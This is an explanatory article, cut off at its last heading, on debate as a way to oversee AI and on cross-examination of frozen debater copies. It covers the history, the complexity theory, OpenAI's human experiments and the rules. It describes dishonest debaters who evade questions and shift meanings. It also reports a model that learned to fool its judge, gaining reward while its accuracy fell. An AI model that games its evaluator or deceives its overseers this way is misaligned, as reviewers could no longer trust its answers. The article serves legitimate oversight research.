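# Cross-examination and consistency enforcement in AI safety debate

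## What AI safety debate is, and what cross-examination adds

AI safety debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. The judge does not need to know the answer, only to follow the argument once the debaters have narrowed it down to a small point. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of work that is hard to check. An AI agent carries out a whole social science project, and the fault is one unreported choice, such as computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and writing up only the most surprising one. An expert could read the finished paper carefully and miss the fault, but a second AI system rewarded for finding it might find it.

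Cross-examination was added to the rules later. It lets a debater question copies of its opponent that have no access to anything after a given point in the debate, and then show the answers to the judge.

### The game and how models train on it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced this kind of debate. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from going easy on the other. The judge's instructions can be as plain as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

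In the intended game, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In experiments, researchers usually assign sides. The honest debater defends the better answer truthfully, and the dishonest debater defends a worse one by any means available. If the honest debater keeps winning under those conditions, a model trained to win should end up honest.

The proposal is mainly a way to train models. In self-play, a model plays the game against itself many times, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever wins. Go programs reached superhuman strength this way, with the rules of Go deciding the winner as the judge does in debate. A novice cannot tell whether a move by a program like AlphaZero is good, but can count the score at the end. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

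Self-play aims at optimal play, where each debater uses the best strategy against an opponent who is also playing optimally. Irving and his co-authors hoped that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. But training might not reach optimal play or stay there. In one failure they describe, the debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose when an opponent lies again.

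### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Debaters may not change their answers partway through. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

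They also tried the idea informally with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and each could reveal a single pixel. Suppose the honest debater points to the cat's green eye, and the liar calls it a blade of grass. There should then be more green above or below it, so the liar has to explain why there is none, and each new lie has to fit the earlier ones.

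Recent evidence is mixed on whether the claim holds for a given judge and subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates on little-known developments in science and technology, after giving about half of them a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single AI adviser arguing for one assigned answer produced no gain. Even after the debate, a judge who is wrong more than 40% of the time is a poor source of reward for training. Results varied when language models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to debate.

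In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them, with a smaller model as judge. When the model trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, and its reward went up while its accuracy went down. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and then held. But this worked only because the researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a cap, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The honest side's advantage therefore depends a good deal on the rules, which is why a rule like cross-examination deserves a close look.

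### Narrowing the dispute to one sub-claim

The complete case for an answer is a tree of claims, each resting on further claims, and it is usually far too large for the judge to read. A debate follows one path down the tree. In a process called recursion, the debaters choose a sub-claim they disagree about, argue over it, and then choose a smaller one inside it, until the judge can settle what is left.

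Debate can save the judge a lot of work, as an example with prime numbers shows. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below one billion. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and so on, until about thirty rounds later the range is down to a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and whether that last number is prime. If Alice told the truth throughout, there is no false half for Bob to name.

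For this to work, a debater has to lose the whole debate if one sub-claim is refuted, however good the other points were. Judges used to ordinary argument may find that unnatural. Each claim also has to keep its meaning from one round to the next. Unlike a count of primes, a sentence about floating ice may change meaning between rounds, and cross-examination is a response to that weakness.

### What a limited judge can check with help

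Theorists use complexity theory to measure how much such rules help a judge. They model the human judge as a program with limited running time, called the verifier, and call the debaters provers. They then work out which yes-or-no questions the verifier can decide correctly under a given set of rules when one prover is honest and the other may use any strategy. These questions form a complexity class. If better rules produce a larger class, the same verifier can settle harder questions.

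Running time is "polynomial" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and theorists treat this as the mark of a feasible computation. "Exponential" time can double with every symbol that the question gains. Five classes matter for debate, and each contains the ones listed before it:

- P: questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
- NP: questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
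- MA: the same as NP, except that the checker may toss coins and may be wrong with a probability below one third.
- PSPACE: questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- NEXP: questions where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, and that a program can check in exponential time.

A judge working alone reaches P. With one adviser who offers a proof, the judge reaches NP. Now let a second adviser reply. Write *H* for the judge's program, *q* for the question, *x* for Alice's statement and *y* for Bob's. Alice can win exactly when

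∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some statement by Alice convinces the judge whatever Bob says in return. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula, and the class grows. The 2018 result is the end point of this series: with optimal play and polynomially many turns, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is a question of this kind. The mathematics is older than the proposal, and Li and colleagues trace the idea to work on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and others in 1981.

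A verifier that can toss coins can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single powerful prover it does not trust. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this theorem fails once the computation has to consult human judgement. Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers each query in one step and cannot be inspected. The judge therefore needs two provers, whose competition makes efficient checking possible again.

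The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and his co-authors offered it as an analogy and did not expect any trainable model to solve everything in PSPACE. They used it to argue that a weak judge need not be the system's limiting factor.

### Frozen copies

An experiment in the 2018 paper suggested that the honest debater wins much more often when the liar cannot change its story. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing pixels one at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In six-pixel debates, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a digit at the start, and 74.4% when it could leave its false answer open and adapt it during the game. The gap was wider with four pixels, at 85.2% against 59.7%.

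Enforcing a single meaning for every phrase in an argument is much harder than making a debater name a digit, and dishonest debaters took advantage of this when OpenAI researchers ran debates between people in 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed the frozen copy as a remedy in *Writeup* (2020).

A frozen copy is a copy of a debater as it was when it made a particular statement, with no knowledge of anything said later. Questioning one is meant to make the debater commit to one meaning or answer before it knows which part of its argument the opponent will challenge. Suppose one step of a dishonest debater's argument is true under one reading of a phrase, and the next step is true under another. In an ordinary exchange, the debater can wait for the challenge and then claim whichever reading suits it, but a frozen copy cannot do this because it has not seen the challenge. If the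 copies all give the same reading, the honest debater knows which step is false and attacks it. If they give different readings, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge. In the idealised mathematical setting, allowing debaters to question frozen copies expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

### Four procedures with one name

The word "cross-examination" is older than any of this and has kept shifting, so that papers using it can be about quite different things.

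In court, cross-examination is an attorney's opportunity to question a witness called by the opposing party, according to NIST's *cross examination*, an entry in a US government lexicon of forensic terms. FindLaw's *Cross-Examination* adds that the purpose is to check the testimony or discredit it. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, 2023) applies this ordinary sense to language models, having one model question another over several turns to bring out inconsistencies in its factual claims. A witness in court remembers the earlier questions and can shape the next answer to fit them, as can a model that still has the conversation in its context.

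In the procedure that Barnes and colleagues proposed, the questioner picks an earlier statement and puts questions to a copy of the debater from the moment it made that statement, so the copy has no memory of what came afterward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) require the copies to be independent of one another, but the copies don't have to come from earlier in the debate. Both debaters and the judge may query copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. The judge may also read selected parts of the transcript instead of the whole. With language models, querying independent copies comes close to the 2020 procedure in practice, since one way to get an independent copy is to delete the debate's earlier messages from the model's input. The copies can also serve purposes other than catching a liar, such as supplying random numbers in one of the 2023 protocols.

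*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for a protocol in which one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single step that does not follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed gate and three give its output and two inputs. The name probably carried over from the 2023 paper, where a similar protocol depends on the judge being free to read selectively. This is a strong result about how little a judge has to read, but because the protocol involves no copies and no questions, it is not evidence that questioning copies works.

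A single paper can also mix these meanings. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses the 2023 protocol with the random numbers and calls the debater who disputes a step the "cross-examiner", although the protocol still uses the separate copies in a different role. From here on, "cross-examination" without a qualifier means questioning frozen or otherwise separated copies of the opponent and showing the answers to the judge.

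## The human debate experiments that led to cross-examination

Cross-examination grew out of debates between people that a small OpenAI team, Reflection-Humans, ran in the second half of 2019 and wrote up in February 2020. Reflection was one of the company's four safety groups. In *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) described the group's task as learning what people want by asking them questions. Because such methods depend on human judges, he wanted researchers to study how well real people judge.

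People also had to play the debaters, because language models could not yet argue a case in ordinary prose. A few months earlier, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) had proposed running debates with two human debaters and a human judge to find out which rules favour the truth, then applying the lessons to AI. Such an experiment has to establish whether the winning strategy is honest. Beating unpractised liars is not enough, because a more skilled liar might still win. A liar had already won one informal trial, on a question from theoretical computer science, because the lay judge misunderstood the question. The judge heard the whole debate, but the honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake.

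Barnes and colleagues use the example of a hired physicist to explain why they experiment with human experts. A layperson who pays the physicist according to how good the answers look will encourage lazy and wrong answers, and an AI system that knew more physics than any human would face the same incentive. If researchers can find rules that get honest answers out of human experts, similar rules might work for training AI. If they can't, getting honest answers out of AI will probably be difficult too.

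### Physics problems for lay judges

In each debate, an honest and a dishonest debater who both understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. After trying other tasks, the team settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for a careful grasp of concepts and little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

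The experimenters had trouble finding questions that attentive judges would often get wrong, that debaters would reliably get right, and that no single insight would settle. A question about slinkies caused problems because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of the toy's behavior, even though videos showed it clearly. Other questions looked promising until someone tried to build the dishonest case and discovered that the wording allowed a second reasonable answer.

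At first the debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The first was judges' accuracy before reading anything. The second, which is harder to beat, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. But the workers rushed, and screening for smart ones did not solve the problem. The team then brought in better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

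After that, the team stopped looking for a statistical edge over a baseline and tried to find rules that gave honesty a clear and systematic advantage. It wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It also wanted experimenters and participants to come away feeling that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. The team expected to change the rules often, and these goals were quicker to check than a comparison with baselines. Team members ran debates, mostly among themselves, worked out what had gone wrong, wrote a rule to prevent it, and ran more debates.

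### Evasion in free-text debate

In the free-text debates, the honest debater often could not narrow the dispute to the faulty part of the opponent's argument. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, and the judge struggled to keep track of which objections were still unanswered. The two sides often just repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive points.

Dishonest debaters also feigned confusion. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether, if the ice had frozen unevenly so that its density varied, the water level would still stay the same after it melted. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?", asked whether the overall density stayed constant, and added a new question about the honest side's own answers. Barnes and colleagues interpreted this as stalling. A judge would find this reply hard to penalise, since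 an honest debater may also need to clarify a question before answering it. The added question also helped the dishonest debater by shifting the debate away from the weak part of their case and towards the opponent's.

A more attentive judge would not necessarily solve this. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview on AXRP, his podcast about AI risk research, that when two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into.

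Some dishonest arguments contained no false statement to attack. The dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. If the dishonest debater made this case compellingly and the honest debater could only attack it, the debate seemed to go worse than when the roles were reversed.

### The structured format and the ambiguity it exposed

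The team responded with a much more restrictive, structured format. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of a few supporting claims, and then both write objections to the other's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection they receive. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The judge decides the whole debate on its last round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

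Because each side both builds a case and attacks the other's, a liar can no longer keep the opponent on the defensive just by offering a framework first. Having both sides write at the same time was also meant to remove any advantage from going first or last.

The format made it harder to change the subject, but it made vague wording more useful to a dishonest debater. Each argument had to fit into 250 characters, which is often too few to define a concept that is new to the judge. Recursion then took one claim out of context, so a dishonest debater could decide whether "the iceberg" included the air bubble depending on the challenge. Judges could not rule against every vague statement, because the honest debater inevitably made them too.

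Barnes first looked for a way to make debaters commit in advance, perhaps by writing down every claim they might need and then arguing only from that list. But an opponent has too many possible lines of attack for anyone to write a complete list. As Barnes recalled to Filan, Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested what became the frozen copy. The opponent can ask the copy for any claim that would have been on the list, so nobody has to write it in advance.

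### Other changes to the rules

The work continued through 2020. In December, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* listed the rules they had adopted, including cross-examination, and the problem each rule was meant to solve.

The judge now compared two answers to a question and picked the better one, rather than deciding whether a claim was true, because some sentences have no clear truth value. For example, "the King of France is bald" is not clearly true or false, since France has no king. Comparing answers also meant that an unsure debater could give a hedged answer and still beat an overconfident one. Each round also included the question of which answer was better given everything the debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could then challenge a misleading implication even when the opponent's claims were all true.

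A different rule dealt with stalling. If the debater who picks the next sub-claim is chosen at random, a liar can return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate may never reach a point small enough to judge. The researchers worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is useless. They therefore made the debater who chose the next sub-claim give up a small part of their score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake lies can give up points several times on the way to it and regain them by winning, while a liar who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never reaches a mistake. If neither debater is willing to give up points, the debate ends.

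Claims about probability needed a new way of scoring. Suppose the honest estimate for some event is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge simply picks the better prediction once the outcome is known, the exaggeration wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and had debaters maximise that score instead of their chance of winning. With a logarithmic rule, the exaggerator gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, over the honest debater when the event happens, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, when it does not. The average result is

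0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09,

so exaggerating no longer pays.

Probabilities can also depend on each other. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a 50% chance would leave out the fact that they conflict. Under the revised rules, the debater can give A a 50% chance and then give B a 0% chance if A is true.

Finding good judges was still difficult. Workers from Positly, an online service that recruits study participants, gave poor verdicts, apparently in part because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano started accepting only people who answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition was meant to ensure that the debate problems, which were considerably harder, would be difficult for the judges. The researchers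 also appointed a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as a judge and could explain the wording of a problem to the debaters without having seen the debate or the answer.

### How much the experiments show

The evidence that free-text debate failed is stronger than the evidence that the new rules fixed it. A few debates are enough to show that a set of rules lets dishonest debaters avoid being caught, and the team produced such debates easily. Showing that a new rule prevents this would take many debates against people trying hard to beat it. Neither the February write-up nor the December update includes a table of judge accuracy, a win rate for either side, or a report that judges reached the 90% target.

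Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They work through their main physics example, listing the answers a liar might give about the iceberg and explaining how the honest debater should be able to win after each one. The team could not test the rule exactly as proposed, because nobody can save a copy of a person. They designed substitutes, such as bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, but had not yet tried that one when they published.

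In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who would seriously try to exploit weaknesses in the debate rules. Outsiders who knew physics well and were good at deception would argue the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour. Judges from Mechanical Turk would have five minutes for the final round. Barnes planned to start with a small pilot, then perhaps add more players or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Such a contest would have provided much better evidence, but the advertisement describes only a plan, and the December update reports no results from one.

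The 2021 interview provides no firmer evidence. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for a process in which people "basically pretend to be the models", and she listed ambiguity among the problems that "we think we just fixed" by changing the mechanism. The researchers moved on when they met a problem they could not fix that way, which was that a large argument can contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Barnes also called the work on that problem "really not very solid" and hoped that someone would test it properly. Throughout, the researchers had been trying to separate deep problems from ones that a better rule would remove. Quick, informal debates are a sensible way to do that, but they give little idea of how often a rule will work.

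Later researchers did measure accuracy, in debates without frozen copies. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters of free text a turn, so free-text debate can help under some conditions. Evasion may have been harder because debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. The 84% accuracy was still below OpenAI's target, though the questions were of a different kind. In 46% of the judges' errors, the honest debater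 had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

Results since 2022 have depended heavily on the setup. In their review of this work, Carro and colleagues note that debate has done better when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and that without this advantage it does not consistently beat a judge who answers alone. In their own experiments, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and could not question a copy of the other debater. Neither their study nor that of Michael and colleagues compared debates with and without cross-examination, so the accuracy figures cannot show how much cross-examination would improve accuracy.

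## The rules for questioning a frozen copy

In the structured format, a debater normally supports their side of a round with two to four short claims. The rules that Barnes and colleagues published in February 2020 let the debater question a frozen copy instead. The steps are:

1. The questioner picks a piece of text from earlier in the debate. It can be a claim, an objection, or an answer that a copy gave under earlier questioning.
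2. The questioner writes a question about that text, in at most 200 characters.
3. Whoever runs the debate makes a copy of the debater who wrote the text, as that debater was directly after writing it.
4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The questioner may repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten. The copies that answer cannot communicate with one another.
6. The questioner chooses one answer to show. The question and that answer go into the transcript of the round in place of the questioner's argument, with a note of whose copy answered.

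Since the judge sees only one answer, a debater should usually look for a contradiction between that answer and something the opponent has said in the main debate. Ten attempts make such a contradiction easier to find, but they may also produce a meaningless stray answer.

The information available to a frozen copy depends on which text it is asked about. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, so a copy questioned about a claim has not seen the opponent's argument from that round. A copy questioned about an objection has seen the opponent's argument but not the objections to its own. Neither copy has been told which objection became the subject of the next round. A copy questioned about an earlier answer has access to that answer, so the questioner can follow up on a vague reply. Its only information about the later debate still comes from the questions.

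The published rules are inconsistent in places. In a short outline, the debater quotes the exchange as part of an argument, while in the detailed version the exchange replaces the argument. The outline also mentions only questions to the other debater, but the detailed wording would let debaters question their own earlier selves.

### Keeping the questioning away from the judge

Questioning takes place between the debaters, outside the main thread of the debate. A question and ten answers to it could run to 2,200 characters, but the judge would read only the question and one answer, at most 400 characters. That is still more than the 250 characters allowed for an ordinary argument. Many exchanges need never reach the judge, because the questioner may only want to know which claim to attack.

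Debaters can also use questions to settle points in advance. If a copy and its opponent both accept a claim, the judge can take it as true, because the experimenters tell the judge to assume that one side is completely honest.

To save more space, debaters can label a piece of text with a number and then refer to it by that number, as in "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)". The judge can trust that each number stands for exactly the words the debater labelled.

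### What the copy's answer settles

The rule also defines what a debater's statement means. Barnes told Filan (2021) that a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant right after writing it, before knowing what came next.

In the comments under the February post, a member of the team applied the same definition to questions. A reader had passed on a trick for turning any question into a yes-or-no question, such as "Should I eat whatever you think I should eat tonight?" The team member doubted that it would work, because a copy of the questioner would not yet know what the other side would recommend, and so could not say whether this meant the same as "Should I eat potatoes tonight?" The copy could answer only a conditional version, "If the other side thinks potatoes are best, is the question about potatoes?" The team member was fairly comfortable defining questions this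 way inside a debate, but less sure about the opening question, which comes from a person. It was unclear whether that question's meaning should include things the person does not know when asking.

Barnes and Christiano stated the rule more simply in December 2020, writing that the copy "will not know which branch of the debate was recursed into". A branch is one of the sub-claims that the debate could have pursued next. The copy may know that it is a copy and that its opponent is looking for a mistake, as long as it cannot tell which sub-claim is under attack. A careless question could reveal the branch, so the questioner should use wording that would fit any of them.

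### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater objects. One of the claims supporting nine is that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and the debate moves to that claim.

The dishonest debater now has to find five primes up to 10. They split the range at 5 and claim that two of the primes are "between 5 and 10". The other three must come from the lower part, and can only be 2, 3 and 5. The trick relies on the ambiguity of "between". If the upper part includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the total includes 5 twice. Excluding 5 from the upper part avoids the double count but leaves only one prime there, 7.

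Before writing any objections, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The reply is "greater than 5 and at most 10". The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime, and shows the exchange to the judge, who has to check only the numbers from 6 to 10. If the reply had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count of two and objected that the two parts do not add up to five different primes.

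The example shows the order of the moves, but freezing the copy makes little difference in it, because the honest debater asks before making any objection, when even the live opponent does not know which claim will be attacked. The copy would matter more one round later, once the debate had narrowed to the upper part of the range. The live opponent could then insist that the range had included 5 all along, while the copy would have to answer without knowing which reading was useful. The ambiguity in "between" is also easier to clear up than the ambiguity in "the iceberg" was in the physics debates.

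### Backtracking when the debaters are people

The researchers looked for rules that would create the same incentives in debates between people without copying. In what they called good-faith backtracking, the debaters replay part of the debate whenever an answer is surprising.

Suppose Alice asks Bob what he meant in round two, and his answer surprises her. They go back to round two, Bob confirms how he will answer that question, and they play on from there, with Alice free to make different moves. If they reach the end without another surprise, each could predict the other's answer to every question they wanted to use. Bob is then bound to his answers much as if he had committed to them at the start.

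A debater who is about to lose could keep claiming to be surprised. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that the game might take exponentially long, and relied on both players to keep to the spirit of the rules. They accepted this because the human game was only a stand-in, and it could depend on some trust if they already believed that real copies would give AI debaters the right incentives. The players also had to tell each other much about their intentions, since the proposal for AI assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows.

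The December update changed the rules so that debaters would discuss in advance how they would answer questions, and a surprised debater could return to the point where the disputed term first appeared. From there, the debater could change both their own answers and their choice of which claim to pursue. Barnes and Christiano still saw a risk of too many replays and wanted a rule that would reward debaters for making their intentions clear from the start.

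### Teams of two

The other substitute relies on partners who have missed part of the debate. Alice and Bob each have a partner, and both partners leave the room before the debate starts. While they argue, Alice and Bob can write as many notes as they like about what they mean. Both of them can read all the notes, but the judge cannot. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit what has happened since his original statement, she can challenge it:

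1. Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes up to the statement that Alice asked about, and answers her question. If she asked in round five about something from round two, Bob's partner reads only as far as round two.
2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate so far, including the notes, and sees both answers without names.
3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

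If Bob has kept to one meaning, the two answers should look alike, and Alice's partner should do little better than chance at guessing. If he has been changing his meaning, his partner will often give a noticeably different answer, and Alice's partner should guess right more than half the time. Barnes and colleagues had not yet tested this method when they published it, and they expected it to have problems that needed fixing.

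Readers soon found problems with the rules. A team with no grounds for suspicion still wins half of its challenges by guessing, so it does better to challenge whenever it thinks its chance of winning over the judge is below 50%, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. A dishonest debater who expects to win only 20% of the time by continuing to argue could raise that to 50% with a baseless challenge. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

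A challenge also passes information between partners, so cancelling it when the answers are identical would not be enough. Alice's partner has to read the whole debate to make the guess. If Alice has left herself with two conflicting answers to choose between, she can call a challenge just so that her partner reads the debate and works out which answer she needs. If only one challenge were allowed per debate, a dishonest team could use it up early to keep it from the honest team.

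The reply that called the flaw fatal also contained a proposed repair. Alice names an earlier round and asks a yes-or-no question. Bob and his partner both answer, with the partner working from Bob's notes up to that round. If their answers differ, Alice wins outright. Alice's own partner takes no part and so learns nothing, which leaves Bob free to challenge her later. According to the reply, the remaining weakness is that Alice could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that an honest Bob and his honest partner might well disagree. The example given was a more sophisticated version of the question of whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it.

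Bob and his partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. One commenter suggested reversing the question at random, so that one of them is asked whether an animal is a dog and the other whether it is not. But Alice could then ask only questions that are easy to reverse. Someone replied that Alice can word her question so that a "yes" helps her own argument, but conceded that "there is something weird here."

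Yes-or-no questions may also fail to catch a debater who has no fixed meaning. The same commenter compared Bob to a player in a word-guessing game who keeps switching to a new word that fits the answers so far. If Alice asks Bob and his partner to name the word, their only good strategy is to have one in the notes. If she asks whether the notes contain a word, the partner may guess that Bob will say "yes" and say it too. Bob's notes could also tell his partner to pretend to have a word. Under the published rules, Alice could read that instruction but the judge could not, so Alice would still need a way to expose it.

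Open questions avoid this problem, but someone then has to decide whether two answers match. "Dog" and "canine" should count as the same answer unless the difference matters to the debate. The commenter had assumed this was the job of Alice's partner, whose guess is a better test than comparing the words.

Another reader worried that Bob's partner might predict how the debate would go and use that prediction to match Bob's answer. This reader preferred that Alice question Bob directly as soon as she suspected he was exploiting an ambiguity. Alice might then have to drop her current line of argument and start another, which would make the debate longer. The honest debater in the primes example avoids this by asking before making any objection.

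The team version in the December update is simpler. When a debater questions an earlier statement, a teammate of the person who made it reads the debate only up to that statement and answers. This removes the guess that a losing team could gamble on. It also gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about how they would answer, because the teammate has to work from them. But the teammate is a different person, and may contradict an honest debater by misreading the notes.

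## How a frozen copy pins down ambiguous and evasive answers

A vague phrase is most useful to a dishonest debater when the argument relies on it twice. Barnes and colleagues describe a debater who defends a false conclusion, Y, in two steps:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

X has two reasonable readings. The first, X₁, is true but does not imply Y. The second, X₂, implies Y but is false. If the opponent challenges step 1, the debater claims to have meant X₁, which is easy to defend. If the opponent challenges step 2, the debater claims to have meant X₂, which does imply Y.

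This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticised. The switch is harder to see in a debate with recursion, because the judge looks closely at only one of the steps. Barnes told Filan that someone who sees the phrase in one context can easily choose the reading that fits there, without realising that the other context needs a different one.

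On every reading, at least one step of the argument is false. If X were true and implied Y on the same reading, Y would be true, and it isn't. The honest debater would win by attacking the false step, but has to choose a step before the opponent has settled on a reading.

### Why asking or explaining may not be enough

If X₁ and X₂ were the only readings, the honest debater could simply ask which one the opponent meant and then choose. The ambiguity becomes serious when the judge cannot read enough text to pin X down. At least two readings then survive every clarification that fits into the debate, and the dishonest debater can still choose between them after hearing the challenge. (The complexity-theory version of the problem replaces X with a computer's memory that is too large for the judge to read.)

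One ambiguous phrase in the physics debates was "the displacement due to the iceberg". Displacement is the amount of water that an object pushes aside. "The iceberg" may or may not include the air bubble inside it. "Due to" may refer to the volume below the waterline or to the effect of the iceberg's weight. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity, or that force minus the slight upward push of the surrounding air. The iceberg also displaces air. Whether a sentence about displacement is correct can depend on any of these choices.

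One dishonest argument went roughly as follows. Once the air gets out, the iceberg sits lower in the water. Its displacement therefore goes up, and the tub overflows. In fact the tub does not overflow. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing the air changes the weight by almost nothing. The ice sinks just far enough to fill the space that the air had taken up below the waterline. The argument still looks sound if the judge examines one step at a time:

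| Reading of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement goes up" | "So the tub overflows" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | True | Does not follow |
| The ice and the air | False | Would follow |

The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues drafted a sentence explaining that the overflow requires the total displacement to rise, while the opponent is now defending only a rise in the ice's displacement. At about 220 characters, it would nearly fill the limit for an argument, and the judge would also have to compare two rounds of the debate to follow it. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas, and they expected the problem to be much worse with unfamiliar concepts.

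### The dilemma for the dishonest debater

Questioning frozen copies takes up none of the judge's time and leaves the dishonest debater with two options, both of which should lose.

If the copies all give the same reading, the honest debater attacks the step that this reading makes false. The live opponent then cannot switch to the other reading without contradicting an answer the honest debater can quote.

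If the copies guess instead, the honest debater can easily expose this by asking several of them the same question. If each of ten copies chose between two readings by tossing a coin, there would be only a 1 in 512 chance that all ten agreed. The honest debater would therefore almost certainly have an answer from a copy that conflicted with whichever reading the live debater then adopted.

Showing the judge a contradiction should decide the debate, because a judge who assumes that one side is completely honest can rule against any debater who has been misleading. Detecting one lie can be much easier than weighing two complete cases.

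An honest debater faces the same questions but can answer them more easily, because an argument with true premises and valid steps has at least one reading on which every premise and step holds. Copies of the honest debater can all look for that reading without knowing about the challenge, while copies of the dishonest debater have no such reading to find.

### The iceberg in three cases

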